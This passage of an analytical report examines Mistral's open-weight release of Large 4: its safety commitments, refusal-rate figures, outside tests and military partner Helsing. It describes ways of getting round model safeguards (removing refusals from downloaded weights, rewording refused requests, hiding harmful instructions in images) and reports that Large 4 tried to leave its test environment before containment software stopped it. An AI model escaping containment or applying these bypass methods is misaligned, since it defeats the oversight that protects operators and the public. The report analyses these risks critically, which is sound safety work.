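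Mistral could also have contested the classification with a decent case. The legal test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and Large 4 is far behind those on the Intelligence Index. The obvious objection is its cybersecurity results, since regulators would naturally worry about a model that carries out hacking tasks the leading closed models refuse. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities and how many businesses use it.

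This argument would conflict with Mistral's marketing. CNA reported that Mistral told customers in October that Large 4 was "closing the gap with frontier models", but to avoid the stricter duties it would have to persuade the Commission that the gap is still wide.

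## Releasing model weights: secure access and the risk of misuse

Neither Mistral nor the European Commission can recall the copies of Large 4 that people have downloaded since 29 October 2026, whatever the Commission decides about the model. Customers who fear losing access to AI want this permanence, but it also lets criminals keep the model. Mistral's Pierre Stock acknowledged that once the model is out, "it's impossible to contain access", CNA reported. He added that he wouldn't be comfortable in a world without open weights.

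### What a permanent copy is worth

Hosted models don't last long. Mistral's documentation for Large 2 (2024) lists its release on 24 July 2024 and its retirement on 30 March 2025. A company that had built a tool on the hosted version had eight months before it needed to switch models and retest everything, while one with its own copy could leave the tool as it was. The successor, Large 3, came out in December 2025, and Mistral (2025) marked it as outdated on 31 October 2026, two days after releasing the weights of Large 4.

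A permanent copy also helps people investigate mistakes. If a bank's model wrongly flags a customer as a fraudster, the bank can repeat the request on the same weights a year later and look for the cause. Outside researchers can run their own tests without asking Mistral, which is why Mistral in 2024 called openness a safeguard for transparency and accountability. Anyone can test how a model behaves, so Liesenfeld goes too far when he objects that real evaluation is impossible without documented training data. But he is right that testers who can't see the data can't tell whether it included the test questions.

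Releasing weights is permanent, which becomes a problem when someone discovers a danger late. Suppose Mistral learned in January that Large 4 was unusually good at attacking a common type of factory controller. It could search its own service's records for customers who had requested such attacks, but it would have no records from private copies, so it couldn't estimate how many people had already used the model this way.

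### From the preview to the weights

Mistral put a preview of Large 4 on its API on 6 October. At that stage it could still monitor requests, change the filters or switch the model off. A public preview can reveal common misuse and obvious faults, but it is less likely to reveal a skilled attacker's best method, because the attacker has good reason not to try it on Mistral's servers.

Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities meanwhile tested the same model "with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities", as Mistral put it. This was probably the most informative stage. Anyone who downloads the weights can weaken the model's refusals, so a version with fewer refusals is closer to what a determined attacker would use. Testers could find out whether it helped an expert break into real systems, or let a beginner do work that used to require an expert. Clubic's *Avec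 Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reported that Mistral had promised to describe its safety tests. But the main safety figure Mistral published with the weights was a refusal rate, which measures neither of these effects.

At least one result was worrying: Stock told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. This could mean anything from a clumsy attempt to reach a website to a serious effort to escape. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had actually escaped their test environments, restricted access to their most capable cyber systems, but Mistral went ahead with its release. Private users who give Large 4 tools and a network connection also need containment software, which they may not have.

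Mistral also kept training the model during outside testing, so people who tested it in early October saw a weaker model than the one Mistral released. The model's score on the Cyber Index rose only from 50% to 51%, which suggests that the testers' findings about hacking still broadly applied. But a test at the start of the month can't rule out an ability that appeared at the end. Mistral could have avoided this by freezing the model before the outside tests and releasing that version.

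Mistral released the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. Its announcement had promised them by the end of the month and named no test result that would make it reconsider, although ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* had made the release sound conditional, reporting that the weights would follow once security tests were complete. Mistral could have waited, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks over the model's hacking ability. The tests seem to have affected the safeguards, since news.at reports that Mistral admits Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its protections in response. It is unknown whether any result could have stopped the release, but the fixed date is a reason to doubt it.

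Mistral kept a specialised version for selected partners, including the French security company Orange Cyberdefense. Mistral can check who these partners are and withdraw their access. How much this protects the public depends on how the version differs from the public model. If the main difference is that it refuses less, somebody who removes the refusals from the public weights gets nearly the same model. If Mistral gave it extra training in security work, an attacker would have to repeat that training, which takes money and skill.

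Testing has continued since the release. Mistral says the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models to understand what they can do. If ENISA finds something dangerous in Large 4, it can warn power companies and software makers, who would then have to protect themselves against a model already in circulation.

### What the 96.6% refusal rate measures

Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, averaged over the cyber-related prompts in three public test sets. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, one of which is malware and hacking. StrongREJECT has about 300 forbidden requests and a scoring method that checks whether an answer would help a wrongdoer. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks with several steps for models that can use tools. Outside researchers wrote all three, but Mistral chose them, ran them and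 counted the refusals.

On the same measure, Mistral reports scores of 95% for the preview, 94% for the Chinese model Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's open model Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The preview's lead over DeepSeek is large enough to be meaningful, but its lead over Kimi K3 is too small. JailbreakBench has only ten requests about malware and hacking, so one different answer changes that set's score by 10 points. If Mistral weighted the three sets equally and asked each question once, the same answer would change the average by 3.3 points, which is more than Large 4's lead over Kimi K3. The comparison leaves out DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the two open models that beat Large 4 on Mistral's chart of cyber capability.

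An average can hide a weak result on one benchmark. If Large 4 refused every request in JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT but only 89.8% of those in AgentHarm, it would still average 96.6%. It would then carry out about one in ten of the harmful tasks that most resemble a real attack. Mistral could show whether this is the case by publishing the three scores separately.

Attackers can also reword a refused request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 3.4% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would succeed about half the time (1 − 0.966^20). Real attempts aren't independent, because the model may refuse some requests however people phrase them and answer others at once. Still, a persistent person's chance of eventually getting an answer is higher than 3.4%, and the developer can't count the attempts made on a private copy.

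Mistral is proud that Large 4 doesn't refuse to reproduce real software flaws, but attackers need to reproduce them too. Mistral says the model can tell defensive from offensive work, but often the only difference is who owns the system, which a model can't check. An attacker who would be refused if he stated his purpose may get help by claiming to be testing his own company's server.

All these figures describe the model as Mistral released it. The model learned to refuse during training, and further training can remove this behavior. Andy Arditi and colleagues demonstrated a quicker method on 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They compared the models' internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found a single pattern that largely controlled whether a model refused. When they removed this pattern from the calculations,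 the models mostly stopped refusing and lost little of their other abilities.

Large 4 is much bigger than those models and might take more work to alter, though no public test of an altered version seems to exist yet. Its 96.6% is not evidence that it would resist alteration. The refusals still help against people who download the model and run it unchanged, but they offer little protection against an organised criminal group with a competent engineer. A better measure of that risk would be how much the version with fewer refusals helped the testers in October. The 96.6% also covers only cyberattacks, not fraud or biological weapons.

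### Which safeguards stay on Mistral's servers

A downloaded copy of Mistral's Large 4 includes the model's own refusals, but *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* warns that it doesn't include the protections around the model. The table compares Mistral's hosted service with a private copy.

| Safeguard | On Mistral's service | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Active | Active until somebody removes them |
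| Filters on requests and answers | Mistral can run them | The operator has to install its own |
| Monitoring for misuse | Mistral watches live use | Only the operator can see the use |
| Closing an abuser's account | Mistral can do it | Nobody outside can do it |
| Correcting a newly found fault | Mistral can do it for everyone | The operator has to install a new version |
| Limits on the specialised cyber version | Mistral selects the users | Doesn't apply, because Mistral hasn't released it |

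One of the filters is a separate moderation model, which sorts text into categories such as threats, criminal content, self-harm and personal data. Mistral doesn't publish the weights of its main moderation service, so a hospital that runs Large 4 with no outside connection can't use it. The hospital can install an open filter from another developer, such as Meta's Llama Guard, but its staff have to choose and adjust the filter and read the alerts.

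In its documentation for Medium 3.5, an earlier open model, Mistral wrote that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls", according to ConductAtlas' *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*. This is reasonable for a hospital, which knows far better than Mistral what its doctors should be able to ask. It doesn't work when someone downloads the model to attack the hospital, because the attacker is then the deployer responsible for the safety controls.

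### The defenders' argument

Mistral argues that open weights help protect against cyberattacks. It says some closed models refuse legitimate security work, while attackers trick the same models into helping them, and that a defender may lose access to a closed model in the middle of an incident. In *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Nolan (2026) describes the target customers as businesses worried about losing access to closed AI, a worry that the June suspension of Anthropic's models made more concrete.

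The argument about refusals is weaker than it looks. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refused the Cyber Index test on reproducing and repairing flaws, but two other closed models, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna, scored 74% and 78% on it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Refusal is therefore a choice by particular developers, and a defender can avoid it by using another closed model. Opus 5.5 and Astra both did better than the preview of Large 4 on the index's other two tests. On one, Astra scored 37% and the preview scored 16%. A security team that uses only Large 4 may avoid refusals but miss flaws that a stronger model would have found.

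Approved access is another way around refusals. OpenAI has given several large European companies access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, according to The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026). This suits a large bank with lawyers and a contact at OpenAI, but a small software company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never get through the application. Anyone can download Large 4 without approval.

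The arguments about confidentiality and continuity are stronger, because they apply even to a closed model that never refuses. Mensch told a French National Assembly hearing in May 2026 that "you can't have the French military's source code scanned by Mythos", Anthropic's restricted cyber model. Whoever runs such a scan could learn where the unrepaired flaws are, and a list of them is valuable to any foreign intelligence service. An army with its own copy of a model can keep the list to itself and continue working if an American supplier withdraws.

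Mensch also said that existing models could already detect vulnerabilities and called the discussion around Mythos "fear-mongering". This is in tension with his sales pitch, because the more ordinary these abilities are, the less urgently defenders need a new model to supply them. The Council of the EU takes a middle position. It says that open models can already improve Europe's cyber resilience, but that the most advanced capabilities are mainly developed elsewhere.

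### What attackers gain

Attackers get the same weights as defenders on the same day. The cost of hardware won't stop many of them. The examples in Large 4's documentation use eight graphics processors, which would cost $32 an hour at the rent of $4 per chip-hour assumed earlier. A ransomware group that expects a payment of several hundred thousand dollars can afford that for months. It would also have no terms of service to follow, and no AI company would hold a record of its use for police to request later.

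Orange Cyberdefense, now a partner in Large 4, has warned that hackers who got past the safeguards on powerful models would be able to run sophisticated attacks on an industrial scale without advanced skills. With open weights, getting past the safeguards requires only the file and some engineering. This doesn't mean a beginner can already run such attacks with Large 4. The French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR (2026), calls for regular reassessment because attackers' use of AI is changing quickly.

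Whether equal access favours attack or defence depends a great deal on how quickly people install patches. Suppose a security company uses Large 4 to find a flaw in the software that controls hospital scanners, and the manufacturer publishes a patch the next day. The hospital needs three weeks to test the patch before installing it. Meanwhile, an attacker compares the old and new versions of the software, asks Large 4 to work out what changed, and has a working attack within a day or two. The hospital is then exposed for almost three weeks, even though the defenders found the flaw first.

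The manufacturer could have avoided this by scanning the software with Large 4 before selling it, when no attacker had a copy. So open weights will probably help defenders most with new software whose makers check it before release and update it quickly. Attackers will probably gain most against old systems that nobody maintains. Hospitals, factories and town halls have many of these systems, and are also the least likely to have staff who could use Large 4 to defend them.

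### How much one more release adds

Mistral's best defence of the release is that attackers already had comparable models, so they had little reason to wait for Large 4. The release adds risk only to the extent that Large 4 lets an attacker do more than the best alternative would. When the weights came out, two other open models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, were slightly ahead of Large 4 on the Cyber Index, and a third, GLM-5.3-Flash, was one point behind. GLM-5.3-Flash has less than a third as many weights as Large 4, so an attacker can run it on cheaper machines.

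The difference is slightly more than zero, because models find different flaws. Suppose one model finds 60 of 100 flaws in a program and a second finds 50. The second adds nothing if it finds only flaws the first already found, but it adds about 20 if its successes are independent of the first's. Defenders can combine models in the same way, so this doesn't clearly favour either side.

The benefit of one more release is also smaller when alternatives exist, since defenders could already download the Chinese models. But some ministries and defence companies won't run a Chinese model on sensitive systems, however well it scores, so Mistral's Large 4 is useful to them. Criminals are willing to use Chinese models, so one more European model probably helps cautious defenders more than attackers, as long as it is no more capable than what attackers already have.

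That condition will be hard to keep. Mistral wants to lead the open-weight developers, and if it succeeds in cybersecurity, attackers will no longer have an equally capable open alternative. Each developer slightly behind the leader can say that its release changes nothing, but a series of such releases steadily increases the capability of the models anyone can download. The Council cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks the most advanced models can complete has been doubling in months rather than years. At that rate, open models a year behind would still become much more dangerous during a single product cycle.

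The supply of Chinese models could also change, since Chinese officials have discussed limiting foreign access. If they did, existing copies would remain, but Mistral's next release might be the strongest open model available to anyone, including criminals. A sound argument for releasing Large 4 in October 2026 may therefore not apply to its successor, and Mistral would need to repeat the comparison before each release.

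### Licences and closed models since 2023

Mistral has never released everything openly. Its licences have moved back and forth between free and restricted.

| Date | Model | Terms | Commercial use without a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Weights not published | No |
| May 2024 | Codestral, for programming | Mistral AI Non-Production License | No |
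| July 2024 | Large 2 | Mistral Research License | No |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| December 2025 | Devstral 2, for programming | Modified MIT | Only for companies with monthly revenue up to $20 million |
| October 2026 | Large 4 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Yes, except for selling access to the model |

Apache 2.0 is a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell a model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* confirms that Mistral used it for Large 3, its strongest open model at the time. Less than a year later, Mistral chose narrower terms for Large 4.

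These differences matter to a customer who wants independence. When Mistral retired the hosted version of Large 2, a company that had downloaded the model could keep experimenting with its copy, but under the research licence it needed a contract with Mistral to serve customers with it. If Mistral did the same with Large 3, the company could keep serving customers without asking anyone, or pay any other host to run the model.

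Mistral still keeps several products closed. *What Mistral AI builds*, from the Iranian site rgb.ir, lists Codestral, the moderation model and Embed, which turns text into numbers for searching, among those without public weights. Mistral published the weights of the first Codestral in 2024, so it has since closed that line, though people who downloaded the first version still have it. The site recommends the Apache-licensed models to readers in Iran, for whom a model they can use matters more than benchmark scores. Most of these readers presumably have harmless plans, but the recommendation shows that a release can reach people far beyond Mistral's European customers.

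The pattern of restrictions fits Mistral's commercial interests better than it fits the models' relative danger. The research licence for Large 2 required companies to pay for commercial use, and the licence for Large 4 stops rivals from selling access to the model. Neither licence would deter criminals, who are already breaking more serious rules. The clearest exception is the specialised cyber version of Large 4, which Mistral restricts because of its capabilities.

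The restriction on selling access could still help with safety. Most people who want to use Large 4 don't own eight graphics processors and will go to a hosting company, which needs an agreement with Mistral. Mistral could require filters and monitoring in that agreement and end it if the host ignored them. It isn't public whether Mistral's hosting contracts contain such conditions.

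## Mistral's voluntary safety commitments and the evidence on its models

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, Mistral and most of the leading American developers promised to decide in advance which test results would stop them from releasing a model. Mistral later released the weights of Large 4 without naming any such result. It doesn't appear to have published the document it promised in Seoul, so outsiders have to judge its models mainly from other people's tests, which vary a lot in quality.

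### The promise made in Seoul

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates from 21 May 2024, and more companies had joined by February 2025. The copy in the AGORA policy database (2024) lists sixteen names, including Mistral, Cohere, Samsung and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), whose GLM models Mistral hosts.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk "intolerable" and the steps it would take to stay below them. If its protections couldn't keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to release details of their thresholds before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

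Each company that signs the voluntary commitments chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can fine it for ignoring them. But by signing, it accepts that there is a point at which it should stop and agrees to tell the public where that point is.

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, shows what a threshold could look like in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches one of the framework's cyberattack thresholds when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. A company would have to secure the weights against most thieves before developing such a model. Before offering it to outsiders, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these measures may not be sufficient.

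If Mistral adopted METR's threshold and Large 4 crossed it, Mistral could still offer the model on its own servers, but it couldn't publish the weights because it can't check the identity of everyone who receives a copy. It is hard to say whether Large 4 crosses the threshold. Tom's Hardware reports Mistral's claim that the preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from security competitions. That is about 37 challenges, but the percentage alone doesn't show how long they would have taken an expert.

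Thresholds matter more for a company that publishes weights, because once the weights are out it can no longer keep a promise to stop.

### No public framework by December 2026

In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral among six companies that had agreed to the commitments but not published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names the same six in a version updated after February 2026. A short web search on 4 December 2026 also found no framework, though it didn't cover every document in Mistral's legal and trust centres. If there is none, Mistral is nearly 22 months late. Zhipu, which develops GLM, is also among the six, so a customer who switches from Mistral's own model to GLM on Mistral's platform still doesn't get a model whose developer has published a framework.

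Mistral may have a framework that the public can't see. If Large 4 carries systemic risk, the Code of Practice requires Mistral to write one and send it to the European Commission's AI Office, but not necessarily to publish it in full. The AI Office could then check limits that a hospital choosing a model couldn't see. A private framework might satisfy the Code, but it wouldn't keep the promise Mistral made in Seoul to publish one.

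The documents Mistral does publish contain little about severe risks. LeMagIT's *Mistral 3*, from December 2025, reports that Mistral now provides a technical sheet for each model because of the AI Act, but that on safety evaluations it mentions only a "proprietary combination of methods". Mistral AI's changelog records a new moderation model in March 2026. Such a model can block harmful answers, but its existence isn't evidence of how Mistral's main models would behave without it.

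Stanford CRFM graded Mistral's disclosures about one model, Medium 3, in December 2025. Mistral earned a point on only one of the twelve questions about risks, safeguards and the stages of release, for describing how it protects its weights from theft. It had disclosed no evaluation of the model's risks, no outside testing before release and no risk threshold for delaying a release. A developer could have earned the point for thresholds by stating that it didn't use any, so Mistral's zero on that question is stronger evidence that it didn't address the subject publicly than that it had no thresholds.

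### What other companies' frameworks contain

Stelling and Murray's study at the non-profit SaferAI covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. The researchers drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, weighted the criteria by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. The examples in the table apply these dimensions to hacking.

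| Dimension | What a developer might write about hacking | Median score | Best of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How a criminal could use the model against a power company, and how testers look for dangers nobody has listed | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much damage the company would accept, and which test score means the model is too close to causing it | 17% | 28% |
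| Risk treatment | Which protections apply at that score, and how the company checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who can stop a release, and who reviews that decision | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows the score of a hypothetical company that combined the best provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies. Its overall score would be 51%. Among the real companies, Anthropic came first with 34%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, which is merging with Aleph Alpha, came last with 8%.

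These scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, but they also found that many companies avoid firm promises. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development can go ahead whatever the tests show without breaking its word. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives companies another reason to stay vague.

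Mistral wasn't among the twelve because the researchers had no framework from it to score. Its absence shows that it hadn't kept its promise to publish one, but not that it tests its models less carefully than Cohere. Stelling and colleagues scored documents and didn't examine what companies did in practice. They point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results. A company with careful engineers and no published framework could be safer than one that ignores a good framework, but outsiders couldn't tell.

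Mistral's customers would learn very little from a framework as thin as Cohere's. A useful one would name the abilities that would lead Mistral to keep a model's weights private, and the tests that measure them. One weakness of the study is that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

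A company that publishes its models' weights can still write a framework. Meta wrote one while it was still releasing the weights of its main models, and it scored highest of the twelve on modelling how a risk could turn into actual harm. Some of the usual contents apply differently to Mistral, though. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes the security of model weights, which matters only until the weights are public. For Mistral, that means before a release and for as long as it keeps a model closed, as it does with the specialised cyber version of Large 4.

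### Last place in the Future of Life Institute's ranking

In summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, included Mistral in its twice-yearly ranking of AI companies for the first time and placed it last of nine. Seven researchers and governance specialists graded the companies in six categories, using public information and the companies' own answers, according to *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, an AFP report published by Boursorama.

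Mistral replied that the method suited closed models and penalised open ones, whose users decide how to run them and can build the safety controls they need. That is true of a hospital that adds its own filters, but it doesn't explain why Mistral came last. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish many open-weight models, and they came fifth, sixth and eighth. Z.ai came fifth without a published framework.

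Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Mistral, unlike most of the companies, hadn't answered the institute's questionnaire despite being contacted many times. Its low score may therefore partly reflect missing information. Mistral said it complies with the AI Act, but in Seoul it had agreed to do more than that.

### Tests of child safety and dangerous weapons

In May 2025 the American company Enkrypt AI published a study of Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, two Mistral models that could read text and images. It tested them with 500 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Davies reports in *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*, for Euronews, that both models gave detailed suggestions when asked how to persuade a minor to meet for sex. Enkrypt calculated that Pixtral Large was 60 times as likely to produce such material as OpenAI's GPT-4o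 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also found the Mistral models 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Enkrypt hid the harmful instructions in image files, where a filter that checks only the user's typed text can miss them. This is a realistic attack, and developers whose models accept images should test for it.

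The figure of 60 is not very reliable, because it depends on a handful of answers from Mistral's competitors. Even if Pixtral Large failed on every prompt, a ratio of 60 would mean that the American models failed on only 1.7% of them. If the American models failed on one prompt in 100 and Pixtral Large on 60, one more failure by the American models would halve the ratio to 30. Enkrypt also benefits from alarming results, because it sells security and compliance services for AI. The two answers that Davies quotes are better evidence than the ratio, since no responsible developer would want its model to give them even once.

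Mistral said it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety", would examine the results in detail and was "partnering with Thorn", an American child-protection non-profit, on this kind of testing. Thorn told Euronews that it wasn't working with Mistral on any such tests, though the two were in discussions. Mistral had joined a set of child-safety principles with Thorn the year before. Mistral AI's *Child abuse prevention* commits the company to applying those principles when it develops, deploys and maintains its models, and the company has promised regular stress tests during development. Either Mistral didn't carry out those tests on the Pixtral models, or the tests missed what Enkrypt found.

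It is unclear whether Enkrypt or anyone else has since run the same prompts on newer Mistral models. The 96.6% refusal rate for Large 4 doesn't show whether that model would refuse them, because it averages results from three sets of written requests, whereas Enkrypt hid its instructions in images.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, rated another Mistral model much more favourably. In its French-language test, *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* has an overall safety rating of "Very Good", the second-best of five grades. The test covers hazards including child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction.

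The two results are compatible because MLCommons tested a chat model together with a filter that checks its answers, whereas Enkrypt attacked different models through images. Customers of Mistral's hosted service can have something close to what MLCommons tested, but those who download a model have to add the filter. Without it, the favourable rating doesn't apply to their installation.

### Russian propaganda

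Two tests from 2026 matter to the governments that buy from Mistral. In one, researchers put 75 questions in three languages to several AI systems, including four versions of Mistral's. The questions covered 14 geopolitical subjects, such as the claim that Russia had "legally evacuated" Ukrainian children. The researchers graded each answer from 1 (endorses the disinformation) to 5 (balanced and correct). All four Mistral versions failed, according to Libertatea's *Mistral, compania emblematică de inteligență artificială din Europa, răspândește propagandă rusească*. At least 12 answers drew directly on sources such as the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik.

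In April 2026 NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sources, found that Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, repeated false claims from Moscow in 50% of cases in English and 56.6% in French. The difference between the languages may be due to chance. If NewsGuard asked 30 questions in each, for example, the difference would be only two answers. But chance is unlikely to explain a failure rate of about half in both languages.

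NewsGuard mainly blamed Pravda, a network of 370 websites meant to fill search results and AI systems with pro-Russian stories. The problem may therefore lie partly in the sources a chatbot finds online. A ministry that runs the model without an outside connection wouldn't receive new articles from those sites, though the model could have learned their claims in training. A foreign ministry that chooses Mistral over a Chinese model to avoid Beijing's account of Taiwan should still check the model's answers about Ukraine.

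### What public institutes have tested

France has had an institute for evaluating AI, INESIA, since early 2025, but it doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of any Mistral model as of 4 December 2026. When Mistral introduced Large 4 in October, it planned to assess the model's capabilities and behaviour with developers, security specialists and public authorities, according to Boursorama's *IA : Mistral tente de revenir dans la course avec son nouveau modèle* (2026). Journal du Net reported that some state authorities would also get private access to test the model's hacking abilities. Neither report named the authorities, so INESIA may have been among them.

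After the tests, Mistral said that work with governments and corporate users had helped improve the model's performance, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. This is useful to a buyer but leaves out what the testers managed to make the model do, which is the safety question. The American institute CAISI has published such results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so customers can read more from a public institute about that model than about Mistral's flagship.

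A report from INESIA would help correct this, but it shouldn't be the only one. The French state owns part of Mistral and has made the company's models available to the armed forces, and the economy ministry helps steer INESIA. A British or EU institute would have less reason to be lenient with Mistral. The EU's cybersecurity agency is already testing open and closed models, and its results would be especially valuable if it published them for each model.

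### Large 4's attempts to leave its test environment

In October Pierre Stock told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. Cybernews adds that Mistral expected this behaviour and was able to prevent it. Stock deserves some credit for mentioning the attempts, but these accounts leave out almost everything a reader would need to judge them.

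The most important missing fact is what the model was trying to do. Suppose testers ask Large 4 to repair a program that needs a missing component, and the model tries to download it but fails because the test machine has no internet connection. The model has tried to go beyond its environment, but this is no cause for concern. Now suppose testers ask it to break into a practice server, and it instead attacks the software meant to contain it, so that it can reach the computer that scores its work. Stock's description would fit this too, but it would be a concern because the model would have ignored the limits of its task.

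A reader would also need to know what instructions the model was given, since a model told to escape would only be following them. The word "expected" might mean that the testers designed the test to provoke an escape, or that similar behaviour had become familiar during training. The second would be more worrying, because the model would have done this without being asked, and Mistral would have known that when it released the model.

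The risk also depends on how often the model makes a serious attempt. Suppose it makes one in every 1,000 tasks and the containment software stops 99% of them. A company that gives the model 10,000 tasks a day would face ten attempts a day, and one would succeed about every ten days. At one attempt in a million tasks, one would succeed about every 27 years. Mistral has released neither the attempt rate nor the share of attempts its containment stops, and a customer who runs the weights may have weaker containment than Mistral's laboratory.

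Mistral could clear up most of this in a few pages by publishing the task, the model's actions, the number of runs and what stopped it. It would also have to repeat the test on the final version, because it trained the model for three more weeks after the preview. An outside institute could then check the account against the original logs.

### Mensch on extreme risks and a slowdown

When American executives warned in September 2026 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, Arthur Mensch called their comments self-serving, CNA reported. In May, he had similarly called the discussion of Anthropic's Mythos model fear-mongering. He suspects that established companies use fear to justify rules that keep out competitors. He also argues that "only an open ecosystem can guarantee the safety of AI".

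The best reply to Mensch is that some people who give the same warning have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who addressed the EU's leaders in Dublin on the same day as Mensch, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Some companies have also given up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to a handful of organisations so that they could repair thousands of flaws before attackers found them. A company interested only in sales could have sold the model to everyone, though the restriction was also good publicity and so doesn't prove sincerity.

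Openness helps with some risks more than others. If a bank's software has a hidden flaw, giving more people a capable model means more people can find and fix it. Openness also helps with models that act against their operators' instructions, because outside researchers can study the weights. But every organisation with a copy must then contain the model by itself, and the amount of harm may depend on the least careful one. Mistral's own report about Large 4 makes the danger of models disobeying their operators harder to dismiss, even though the attempts it describes may have been trivial.

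None of this shows that AI is likely to destroy humanity, and Mensch is right that a competitor's warning isn't evidence by itself. His reply would be stronger if he said which result would change his mind, and a framework with thresholds would include that.

Several people, including Ursula von der Leyen, also called in September for slower development at the frontier. Mensch doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he supports or opposes a slowdown. His known remarks are about the motives of those who warn. Whether a slowdown would benefit Mistral commercially would depend on its terms. Mistral would have time to catch up if only the leading American developers slowed down, but if the limits applied to every developer of large models, it could stay 33 points behind Google on the Intelligence Index and would be unable to use its investors' €3 billion as planned.

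Mistral already agreed in Seoul not to develop or deploy any model whose severe risks it couldn't keep below its own thresholds. A government that wanted to negotiate a slowdown could start by asking Mistral what those thresholds are.

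## Helsing and the safety of military AI

The thresholds Mistral promised in Seoul are meant to stop a model from helping people cause severe harm. Helsing's products are designed to cause harm, so refusal rates can't be used to judge their safety. A strike drone is safe, as far as a weapon can be, if it attacks only what a person has lawfully chosen and that person can still call it off. An operator of Helsing's HX-2 confirms the target before the final dive, but there is no public information on what the drone does if it loses contact before then.

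### Where AI acts in Helsing's products

Helsing's Altra software connects surveillance drones, strike drones and artillery. According to Janes, an operator can use Altra's ground station to take control of a drone and designate a target. Suppose software on board a surveillance drone marks a shape in its video as a probable tank and passes the position up the chain of command. If the shape is actually a tractor, the error reaches everyone who relies on that report.

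The HX-2 weighs 12 kilograms, carries up to 4 kilograms of explosives and other payload, and flies up to 100 kilometres. Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK* describes three uses of its onboard AI. The drone navigates without satellites by comparing the ground below with a stored map. It recognises and classifies possible targets. It also keeps tracking the target in the final approach, even if the radio link fails.

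Helsing's Centaur software flies a fighter aircraft. The company also works on electronic warfare for Germany's Eurofighters and plans an uncrewed combat aircraft, the CA-1 Europa, which should first fly in early 2027.

### The Gripen flights

In May and June 2025 Centaur flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in practice combat beyond visual range, in which aircraft find each other with sensors and fire missiles from a distance. A pilot on board switched Centaur on and, according to Helsing (2025), a safety pilot could take back control at any time. Centaur chose the manoeuvres and signalled when to fire, but firing remained the pilot's job.

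In the third test, on 3 June, the opponent was a Gripen D with a human pilot. Saab (2025) says the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off the data from command and control. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two tests used a simulator, while Saab counts three real flights. Both accounts could be right if the Gripen E flew against a simulated opponent in the first two tests.

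Engineers had trained Centaur by having it fight itself in a Gripen simulator. Antoine Bordes, Helsing's vice president for AI, estimated that in a few hours it had gained the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's flying, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*. That figure doesn't measure how well Centaur flies, and software that has only fought itself can learn tactics that fail against other opponents, so the flight against a human was the more informative test.

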